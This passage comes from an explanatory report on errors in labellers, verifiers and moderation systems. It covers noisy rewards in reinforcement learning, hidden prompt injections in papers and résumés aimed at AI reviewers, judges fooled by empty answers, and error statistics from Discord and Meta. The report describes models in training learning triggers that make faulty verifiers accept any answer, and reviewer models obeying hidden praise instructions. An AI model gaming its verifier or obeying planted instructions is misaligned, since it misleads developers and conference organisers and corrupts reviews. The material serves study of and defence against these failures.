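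The average J does not show this difference. When a question's stored answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts a mistake that the model is known to make, so J for that question is below zero. If 10% of the stored answers are wrong, the average J can be well above zero while training still pushes the model toward wrong answers on a tenth of the questions. Zhu and Kang found that accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the stored answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

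Training settings account for some of the remaining disagreement. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time, penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, and left out clipping, a common limit on how far a single step can change the model. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about six points. The theory that random errors only slow learning applies to training without that penalty and with as much time as the model needs, so the large drops in these runs do not contradict it.

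"Good enough" does not describe all of Plesner and colleagues' own results. They replaced the tests with a language model that had to predict whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and the true score then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct work, but the smaller one's approvals were less often right. There was only one run per judge, so the cause of the smaller judge's failure is uncertain.

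A developer therefore needs to know whether a verifier's errors repeat, as well as how often they occur. Errors that vary randomly from one occasion to the next mainly slow training, but repeated errors can lead the model to learn something false. Repeated errors are most dangerous when the verifier wrongly rewards one easily produced pattern on many questions.

### Remedies tested during training

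A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two corrections. The first needs both error rates and adjusts the rewards much as Natarajan and colleagues' method adjusts the loss. The second needs only the false-negative rate, n, and gives accepted answers a weight of n and rejected answers a weight of n − 1.

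With 20% false negatives and 10% false positives, the average weights are

correct answer = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0

wrong answer = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.7

The model moves away from wrong answers, which makes correct ones more likely. Cai and colleagues had to apply both corrections after the usual scaling within groups, because that scaling subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which would have undone a correction that only shifted and stretched the rewards.

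The experiments tested the corrections on artificial errors with 20% false positives and either 5% or 45% false negatives, depending on the answer's format. Without correction, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after. With correction, it rose to 31.2% or 31.9%, depending on the method.

Cai and colleagues also trained four models with real verifiers. They compared a rule checker, a small language-model judge, and "appeals", in which the judge re-examined answers that the rule checker had rejected. In a final condition, they used the appeals to estimate the false-negative rate and then applied the second correction. The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks.

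| Model | Before training | Rule checker | Judge | Appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Training with rewards from the judge gave worse results than training with rewards from the rule checker for all four models, and it left the Llama model worse than it had been before training. Appeals alone helped only one model. They can recover correct answers that the rule checker missed, but they also let the judge approve wrong answers that the checker had rightly rejected. Adding the correction to appeals improved results by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule checker.

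Gupta and Joshi report better results for appeals in another study, where rechecking rejected answers added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. But a much more accurate verifier does not always produce a much better model. One that was far better than a standard rule checker at classifying answers improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

These corrections assume that errors are at least roughly random. The second one failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong stored answers, and nobody has tested either against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

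One option for those errors is to train the judge to resist tricks a model has already found. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned a judge on phrases that had fooled it. This cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But when the researchers searched again, they found new phrases that the fine-tuned judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

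Changing what the verifier checks can remove a loophole more thoroughly. On the logic puzzles, rewards stayed close to true performance when the verifier also tested the proposed rule on an equivalent version of the puzzle, because the model could no longer pass by listing the original examples. This fix is specific to the task, and the developer has to know about the loophole first.

When only some errors can be fixed, the choice of which to fix matters. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, two repairs removed the same number of errors, but final accuracy differed by up to 38 points. They recommend starting with wrong answers that the model already gives to many different questions.

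Egashira and colleagues used a trusted verifier for some training steps. Once every ten steps was enough to fix most of the runs that had stopped improving too early. The runs that collapsed needed it every second step, which would be expensive if the trusted verifier were a person or a very large model.

Training with the trusted verifier usually did not remove the trigger from the models' answers. The models learned to include it in correct answers, and the faulty verifier then accepted everything they wrote. Because the faulty verifier gave every answer the same reward, the models learned only from the trusted steps after that. A developer who later used the faulty verifier to evaluate the finished model would get a perfect score whether or not its answers were correct.

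All of this evidence comes from a small range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, few used models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most used mathematics problems. The survey found no controlled training studies of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on a single task or a few models.

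## Content made to obtain or avoid a label

A model in training finds a labeller's mistakes by trial and error. People can also read the published rules, learn tricks from one another and guess what a program looks for. They use this to avoid labels such as "spam" or to obtain labels such as "accept". Some people who supply labels also cheat, by having a language model do the work.

### Avoiding a label

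Some of the earliest research on this problem concerned spam. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed that a filter can lose accuracy soon after release because senders learn to defeat it, and that engineers could respond only by repeatedly rebuilding it by hand. They modelled the contest as a game in which the sender makes the easiest changes that will get a message through. They then designed a filter that allows for those changes when it scores a message, and in their experiments it did much better than an ordinary filter. But it has to treat some innocent messages with more suspicion, because a spammer could have disguised spam to look like them.

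On moderated platforms, users get past keyword lists with misspellings, euphemisms and code words, often called algospeak. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) examines how a heavily coded message may also confuse the people it is meant for. The researchers compiled 700 examples of coded terms from English misinformation about Covid-19, at five levels of coding, and used seven language models as readers to test how easily the terms could be detected and understood. Both became harder as the coding became heavier. Since all the readers were language models, the experiment can't show where the balance between evading filters and being understood lies for people. It also doesn't measure how common coded language is on real platforms or how much it reduces the recall of their filters.

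The limit is weaker in a closed group whose members all know the code. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which platforms ban particular terms and users invent substitutes. Users also turn to pictures and sounds, which a text filter doesn't process, and to ordinary words that have a second meaning within the group. The codes change quickly. Some pop-music imagery now used in these videos was less associated with eating disorders before the early 2020s, so a classifier trained on older videos could easily miss it.

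Coded language is hardest to police when it uses ordinary words, because a ban also affects everyone who uses them innocently. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million conversations break a rule. Suppose that in 300 of those, people start using an everyday word as code, and the classifier misses them all. Banning the word would also affect the 20,000 innocent conversations in which it appears.

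| Stage | Violations caught | Innocent conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the code word | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 300 rule-breakers adopt the word | 665 | 9,990 | 6.2% |
| The platform flags every use of the word | 965 | 29,790 | 3.1% |
| The 300 switch to another word | 665 | 29,790 | 2.2% |

Flagging the code word restores recall but almost triples the number of innocent conversations flagged. When rule-breakers switch to another code, the extra false positives remain. Frequent retraining therefore helps only if the platform also stops flagging codes that have gone out of use, but rule-breakers can then return to them. A misspelling that nobody uses innocently is much safer to ban.

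### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some researchers who review papers for conferences and journals give the papers to a language model. Authors can exploit this with a prompt injection, an instruction placed in a document in the hope that a model will obey it as if the user had written it.

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such papers by searching for typical phrases. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, two did both, and three dictated which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. The true number is probably higher, because authors can include an instruction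 in the copy they submit for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites, including SSRN, or in published papers. Cases have since appeared in both places. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes an SSRN preprint with an instruction hidden in a figure, which was missing from the journal version. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation* reports that in November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper whose authors had confirmed adding a hidden instruction to the revised manuscript.

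The authors Nikkei Asia contacted disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. One, at KAIST in South Korea, called the instruction inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a conference. Another, at Waseda University in Japan, defended it as a check on "lazy reviewers" who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would not need to favour the author. It could tell the model to review a different paper. But Lin also notes that many of the instructions are nearly identical, which suggests that some authors copied them without much thought.

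The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), from which the KAIST author planned to withdraw, responded that month. ICML's *Publication Ethics* classes a hidden prompt as misconduct if its purpose is to obtain a favourable review, even though the conference had forbidden reviewers to use language models. It compares hiding such a prompt to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. The organisers found such prompts in a handful of papers they had already accepted. They reported the authors to the conference's board but didn't reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away.

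The instructions can work very well. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten language models review 1,000 papers submitted to another conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The table shows how often six of the models rated a paper as borderline accept or better. Human reviewers did so 43% of the time.

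| Model | No hidden instruction | Instruction to praise | Instruction to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

The instruction to praise almost doubled GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate, but the two Gemini models and Mistral Medium already accepted at least 85% of papers, so it had little room to raise theirs. For those three, the last column better shows how much the hidden text controlled the reviews. The two models that resisted the hidden text also gave, in more than half of cases, ratings that don't exist on the review form, so they may have been bad at following instructions of any kind.

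Other tests found smaller or less consistent effects. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a hidden instruction raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models on 898 papers and found that the effect varied sharply between model families. In Lin's tests, hidden instructions made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for critical comments. None of these experiments measures how often an instruction has changed a real decision, which also depends on the other reviewers and how closely they read the paper.

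Job applicants use the same trick on programs that screen résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) applied a detector to 196,682 résumés and flagged 2,030, or about 1%, which the researchers consider a lower bound. But the detector's precision in validation was 86.1%. If it was the same across the collection, about 280 of the flagged applicants had not hidden any instructions. That error rate is acceptable for estimating how common the practice is, but an employer who rejected every flagged applicant would treat those 280 unfairly.

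### Rewording for a labeller

Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, raised AI reviewers' ratings by rewording only the abstract, without changing the scientific content. Unlike hidden text, such rewording is not clear evidence of an attempt to cheat. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original AI review had recommended rejection. On a 10-point scale, ratings rose by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Scores for the soundness of the research also rose. Rewording the abstract of a ten-page paper took about five minutes and cost $1.

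*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites another study in which rewriting papers without changing their content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. These results are harder to judge than hidden instructions because authors are supposed to write clearly, and a better abstract deserves a somewhat better score for presentation, though not for soundness. A conference could ban hidden text but hardly editing, and Gal notes that the rewritten abstracts are hard to distinguish from ordinary revision.

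Website owners have long written pages to rank well in search engines, and some of those pages end up in training data. The supposed Oromo text that Caswell and colleagues found, which repeats "essay" many times, may have come from sites that used the word to attract searches. Features that raise a page's search ranking can also help it pass a quality classifier, whether or not the owner has heard of such classifiers.

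There seems to be no direct evidence of pages written specifically to pass a pretraining filter. The nearest finding comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which identified 12,075 instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, from only 285 hosts. This shows that text written to manipulate AI systems reaches the raw material for training, but not that it survives filtering. Of the instructions, 5,408 were in the headers that a server sends along with a page. Developers would normally discard these headers when they extract the page's text.

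Most site owners would gain little from getting their pages into a training set. An attacker has a stronger motive, since a few hundred planted documents can be enough to teach a model a hidden response.

### Labellers who hand over the work

Developers and researchers often pay people online to label or write text, partly to get gold labels that don't depend on a language model. The workers usually earn a fixed amount per task, so they can earn more by having a chatbot do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated an earlier summarising task on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written summaries to estimate that 33–46% of workers had used a language model.

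A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at about 30% when workers received no instructions about language models. Asking workers not to use them and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. Both studies used summarising tasks, where a chatbot saves a lot of effort. Workers have less reason to use one when they only have to click "toxic" or "harmless", so the figures may not apply to simple labels. The figures also date from 2023, and far more people use chatbots now.

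Gold labels copied from a language model can make a similar model look more accurate than it is. Suppose that a judge is right about 80% of items, and that 40% of the gold labels come from workers who asked the same model. If the other workers are always right, the judge will agree with the gold labels

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 100% = 88%

of the time. Collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't remove the error.

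Some scientific reviewers, who are unpaid, also use language models after agreeing not to. ICML 2026 assigned some reviewers, all of whom had accepted the condition, to a group that could not use language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked compliance. They hid an instruction in each submitted paper telling any language model to include two specific phrases in its review. They picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use the right pair by chance. People also inspected every match.

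The check found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers in this group. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rule. Because the check was designed to produce very few false positives, it missed many violations. It mainly caught people who gave the whole paper to a model and pasted the result into the form. It failed whenever the model did not follow the instruction.

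Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21% of reviews at a 2025 AI conference were probably machine-written, a much higher figure than ICML's. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because ICML counted only reviewers who had agreed not to use language models.

### Judges that approve empty answers

Language-model judges are the labellers most often studied for exploitable errors. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them on five collections of mathematics and general reasoning questions. Each judge received a question, the correct answer and a response, and had to decide whether the response was right. The ten responses used in the test were very short and contained no answer, so every approval was a false positive.

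The table gives the average rate for nine of the judges and the highest rate for any one response on any one collection. It also shows how well each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa. The last three judges are models fine-tuned specifically for judging.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty answers approved (average) | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
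| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Not reported | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | Not reported | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A model's agreement with people is a poor guide to whether it will approve empty answers. Qwen2.5 72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it approved two thirds of the empty answers. An ordinary test set contains few or no such answers, so it can't reveal the problem. Averages can also mislead. General-Verifier was fooled less often than GPT-4o on average, but one response fooled it 87% of the time on one collection, and a model in training needs only one response that works.

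Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model approved the fewest empty answers, but it hardly agreed with people. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters agreed well with people and had fairly low false-positive rates, but the rates rose at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues have only a tentative explanation for this. All of these judges are now old, and newer ones may do better.

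### Several judges, hardening and secrecy

Several judges can catch one another's mistakes only where their errors differ. If nine judges each approve 20% of wrong answers, a majority will approve only about 2% when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they all make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. Better ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. In another study, though, a method that allowed for shared errors neutralised two of the known empty answers.

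Asking the same judge several times is also unreliable. Zhao and colleagues had two judges reason before deciding and took the majority of five verdicts from each. The average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5 72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5 7B. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better on school mathematics, where it cut the 72B model's rate from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

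Hardening means training a judge on examples of the trick. Zhao and colleagues made Master-RM by adding 20,000 opening sentences of answers, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary judging examples. The added sentences included none of the ten test responses, and the judge's agreement with people stayed high. But most of the improvement may have come from the ordinary examples. Multi-sub RM was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on only the ordinary examples, and it approved 1.1% of empty answers, compared with 12.6% for the original model.

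A fixed list of tricks is also an easy test for a hardened judge. In the training study described earlier, hardened judges still approved newly found inputs 8.75% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that before hardening, the same kind of search pushed false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. They treat this as an upper bound, because more realistic inputs reached at most 58%. A developer who hardens a judge should therefore search for new tricks afterwards. The developer should also check how many correct answers the judge now rejects, because a judge can reject nearly all wrong answers simply by being too strict, as the mathematics reward model described earlier did.

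Keeping the rules secret offers limited protection. Gal's reworded abstracts raised scores even when the rewriting method had no information about which model would review the paper. ICML's trap caught hundreds of people even though its method was public for almost the entire review period. Secrecy hinders people who need to know the exact rule, but many tricks work on several labellers at once.

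Secret checks can also cause errors. The NeurIPS conference hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used language models, as The Transmitter reported in *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). One reviewer, Sören Auer, noticed the text after converting a paper to another format, assumed that its authors had put it there, and rejected the paper. Auer withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper and reading an online discussion. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who noticed the text in only one paper might never have asked.

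## Error records of deployed content moderation

Social media platforms apply content labels on the largest scale and act on them at once, removing posts or suspending accounts. Their records show how labellers fail on real traffic and what happens to people whose content is mislabelled. On Facebook, programs made 19.3 million of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the European Union in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

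A platform's past decisions also become labels for new content. Facebook's matching software typically removes identical or nearly identical copies of content Meta has already judged to break its rules, so one wrong judgement can lead it to remove every later copy of a harmless picture. Past decisions affect language models less directly, through training. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays Financial Times reporting, Meta trains its moderation models on its human reviewers' past decisions.

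### The Discord bans

In early July 2026, users of the chat service Discord reported losing their accounts after posting pictures of chessboards, spreadsheets and inventories from the game Minecraft. The company's statement, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), describes this sequence:

1. A program compared each uploaded image with known harmful material and flagged the harmless image as a match.
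2. Discord's system should then have paused the user's uploads until someone had checked the image. Because of a bug, it banned the account.
3. A member of staff reviewed the case and cleared the account.
4. The same bug stopped the system from lifting the ban, so the user stayed locked out.

According to Discord, human reviewers looked at the cases of users who were wrongly banned and decided them correctly, but their decisions had no effect. Some coverage, such as Level Up's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* (2026), instead blamed a glitch that bypassed human review.

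Grid-like images caused only a small share of the mistaken bans. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, attributed about 200 bans over one weekend to them and about 8,000 more since May to other harmless images. The company's full statement, which the forum user donn reproduced in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts* (2026), gives 8,200 accounts before that weekend and 200 during it. Discord announced that it had restored them all, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that X users attached a correction to the announcement disputing this.

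Nobody outside Discord knows why grids matched. Several users suggested that people had used grid patterns to hide banned images from automatic detection, and that the system had therefore begun to flag grids in general. Origo's *Ok nélkül letiltott 8 ezer felhasználót a népszerű csevegőprogram* (2026), a Hungarian news report, repeats this theory, but Discord has not confirmed it. If the theory is right, grids were used like an everyday word that a group adopts as code.

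The matching method could also explain the bans. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes perceptual hashing, which a Reddit user believed to be the cause. A program turns the image grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and records how bright each square is compared with its neighbours. The resulting code stays nearly the same when someone compresses or resizes the picture, so platforms use it to find copies. But this process leaves little to distinguish a chessboard from a spreadsheet, so a single grid-like picture in the database might match many unrelated ones. This is also a guess, since Discord's statement did not name the method.

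The case provides little evidence about the precision of Discord's labeller, because Discord did not report how many flags were correct. The 8,400 wrongful bans affected fewer than one in 20,000 of the more than 200 million people who use the service each month. The company expected false positives and employed people to catch them, but it apparently had no routine check that accounts cleared by staff were open again. Such a check could have exposed the bug in May.

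### Meta's comparison with human reviewers

The Decoder reports that language models had already replaced about half of human reviews at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and that the company planned to raise the models' share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta says that in tests since March, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations.

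Both figures are relative, so they mean very little without the baseline rates. Making 13% fewer mistakes could mean an error rate of 26.1% instead of 30%, or 0.87% instead of 1%. Catching 10% more violations could mean finding 22% of them instead of 20%, or 88% instead of 80%. It is also unclear whether "mistakes" includes missed violations or only wrongful removals.

A second difficulty is that the gold labels, the decisions treated as correct in testing, may themselves be wrong. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it. That is a reasonable standard, and probably better than ordinary reviewers' decisions. But if the experienced reviewers misread the rules in the same way as the people whose decisions trained the model, the test will count the model's errors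 as correct when it repeats that misreading.

The model could even outperform the average reviewer without having learned the rules any better, because training averages out reviewers' random errors but not the errors that most of them share. A 13% improvement could therefore come entirely from removing some of the random errors, with all the shared ones remaining.

The figures are also averages over very different tasks and languages. In early tests on sexual solicitation, Meta's systems caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the tests are comparable and the overall improvement is 13%, other areas must have improved much less or got worse.

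Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but coverage does not measure how accurately the systems label content in each language. Suppose that human reviewers make mistakes equally often in every language. A model could make 20% fewer mistakes than the reviewers on four fifths of the content and 15% more on the remaining fifth, and still average 13% fewer. The published figure would not show that people who post in the languages of that last fifth were worse off.

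Some employees believe something like this is happening. *The Guardian* reported their concerns in November 2026, and *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) summarises them. The employees said the tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and quickly remove legitimate content, leaving users few ways to appeal. Layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two thirds. An insider in the *Financial Times* story also objected that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that such a fast rollout had too little oversight.

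These accounts do not include error rates, so they do not refute Meta's averages. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. This count does not refute the averages either, because it does not establish how many takedowns were mistakes, and more people may have learned where to report them. Meta denies political bias and points out that users can appeal. It could settle part of the dispute by publishing the two error rates for each major language.

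### What the published error rates measure

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct across its moderation as a whole, and put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, the averages were around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Neither report separates the decisions of language models from those of older software and people.

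The 2025 report also states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This figure is far lower than the error rate of one removal in ten because it divides the same mistakes by everything that users posted.

| Published figure | What Meta counted | What it compared the count with |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.1% (third quarter of 2025) | Wrongful removals | All content posted |
| About 1 in 10 (third quarter of 2025) | Wrongful removals | All removals |
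| About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram (end of first half of 2026) | Wrongful removals | All removals |
| 13% fewer (tests since March 2026) | The models' mistakes | Human reviewers' mistakes |

The small percentage in the first row still represents a large number of items. Users produce hundreds of billions of items on the two platforms in a quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

Instagram's rise in precision from just over 87% to about 92% is a real improvement if Meta measured it the same way both times. But a platform can raise precision by removing only the most obvious violations, for example by setting a higher threshold, and Meta had announced in January 2025 that it would allow more speech. Judging the change also requires knowing how much harmful content the platform now misses.

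Meta uses labelled samples to estimate prevalence, or how common rule-breaking content remains, so the estimate can change when the labelling does. In the last quarter of 2025, the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to changes in reviewers' training and procedures, which affected how they labelled the samples.

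In the same report, Meta announced that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The following report showed the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credited language models it had deployed to close gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but the measurement method had apparently changed too, and the earlier change in labelling had moved Instagram's figure by a similar amount. If similar models both remove content and label the samples, violations that neither can recognise will drop out of the statistics but stay on the platform.

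Averages over time can also hide errors. Meta reported a generally consistent rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. A post removed during that period was much more likely to have been removed by mistake than the average post removed that quarter.

### The European reporting rules

In the European Union, providers must publish such figures by law. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and other intermediaries, has required them since February 2024 to report on their moderation at least once a year. Very large platforms and search engines must report twice a year. The European Commission says these reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation.

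At first, each company could choose the layout of its reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common machine-readable templates, and the first reports to use them were due in late February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes the templates as covering the share of decisions made with full or partial automation, indicators of accuracy, and the number of internal appeals that upheld or reversed a decision.

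A shared template makes the numbers easier to find, but they still don't measure the same thing because each platform has its own rules. The same post can be a correct removal on one platform and a false positive on another. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the first systematic evaluation of data quality under the new reporting rules, and it covers the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. Its title suggests that the harmonization was disorderly.

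Even with identical rules, differences in the mix of content would distort a comparison. Facebook's DSA report for the first half of 2025 shows that the company uses automation unevenly.

| Reason for removal | Items removed in the EU | Share removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
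| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |
| All reasons, including others | 23,800,120 | 81% |

Spam makes up 56% of Facebook's automated removals. Suppose that 1% of a labeller's spam removals are wrong and 10% of its other removals are. With Facebook's mixture, its overall error rate would be about 5%. On a platform where spam made up 10% of automated removals, a labeller with the same two error rates would have an overall error rate of 9.1%. The overall rate is therefore of little use for judging how accurately a labeller removes hate speech.

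The table also suggests that Meta keeps people involved in the categories where context matters most. A threat and a joke about a threat, for example, can use the same words. If language models take over those categories, the overall error rate for automation could rise because the average would include harder cases, even if every category becomes more accurate than it was under human review.

### Why successful appeals undercount errors

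Platforms can estimate errors with little extra work by counting successful appeals, because users find the cases and platforms have to review them anyway. But this method reveals a mistake only if a user contests it and the second decision is better than the first.

Suppose a platform removes a million items, 100,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 10% of the wrongful removals and 2% of the correct ones. Human reviewers reverse 90% of the wrongful removals that reach them and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones. The table compares this case with two others that have the same true error rate, 10%.

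| Appeal system | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals reversed | Share of removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 28,000 | 9,900 | 35% | 1.0% |
| Human reviewers, half as many appeals | 14,000 | 4,950 | 35% | 0.5% |
| A program that repeats most of the original mistakes | 28,000 | 2,180 | 8% | 0.2% |

In the last row, the program reverses 20% of the wrongful removals and 1% of the correct ones. A company could therefore halve its apparent error rate by making the appeal form harder to find, or cut it further by giving appeals to a program much like the one that made the first decision. Neither change would restore any more posts. The share of appeals reversed, by contrast, greatly exaggerates the error rate in the first two rows, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

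Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI. Both could be true if programs handle the first stages and few users reach a person.

People in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its staff do not answer to the platform that made the decision, which removes one source of bias, but it still sees only the cases that somebody cared enough to pursue. It also accepts complaints about harmful content that a platform left up. Internal appeals by authors cannot reveal those errors, because an author whose rule-breaking post stays up has no reason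 to complain.

### Tests by outsiders

A random sample avoids the bias of counting only the errors that people complain about. YouTube's brief blocking of a popular chess channel in June 2020 prompted *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2021). The channel's owner, Antonio Radić, suspected that talk of "black against white" had triggered the block, but YouTube gave no specific reason. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh ran two hate-speech classifiers on about 682,000 comments from five chess channels and read a random sample of 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged. About 82% of the sample was not hate speech.

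The classifiers had a precision of 18% on the chess comments, which were very different from the conversations they had been trained on. Chess players constantly write about black, white, attacks and threats, which the classifiers could mistake for hate speech. Actual hate speech is probably rare in their comments, which would also lower precision. The study did not test YouTube's own system, so it cannot confirm Radić's suspicion. Its sample included only flagged comments, so it also doesn't show how much hate speech the classifiers missed.

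*How accurate are online hate speech detection tools?* (2024), a study by the regulator Ofcom, compared two classifiers on the same collection of labelled posts. The toxicity classifier Perspective found 13% of the hate speech, while HateXplain found 78%.

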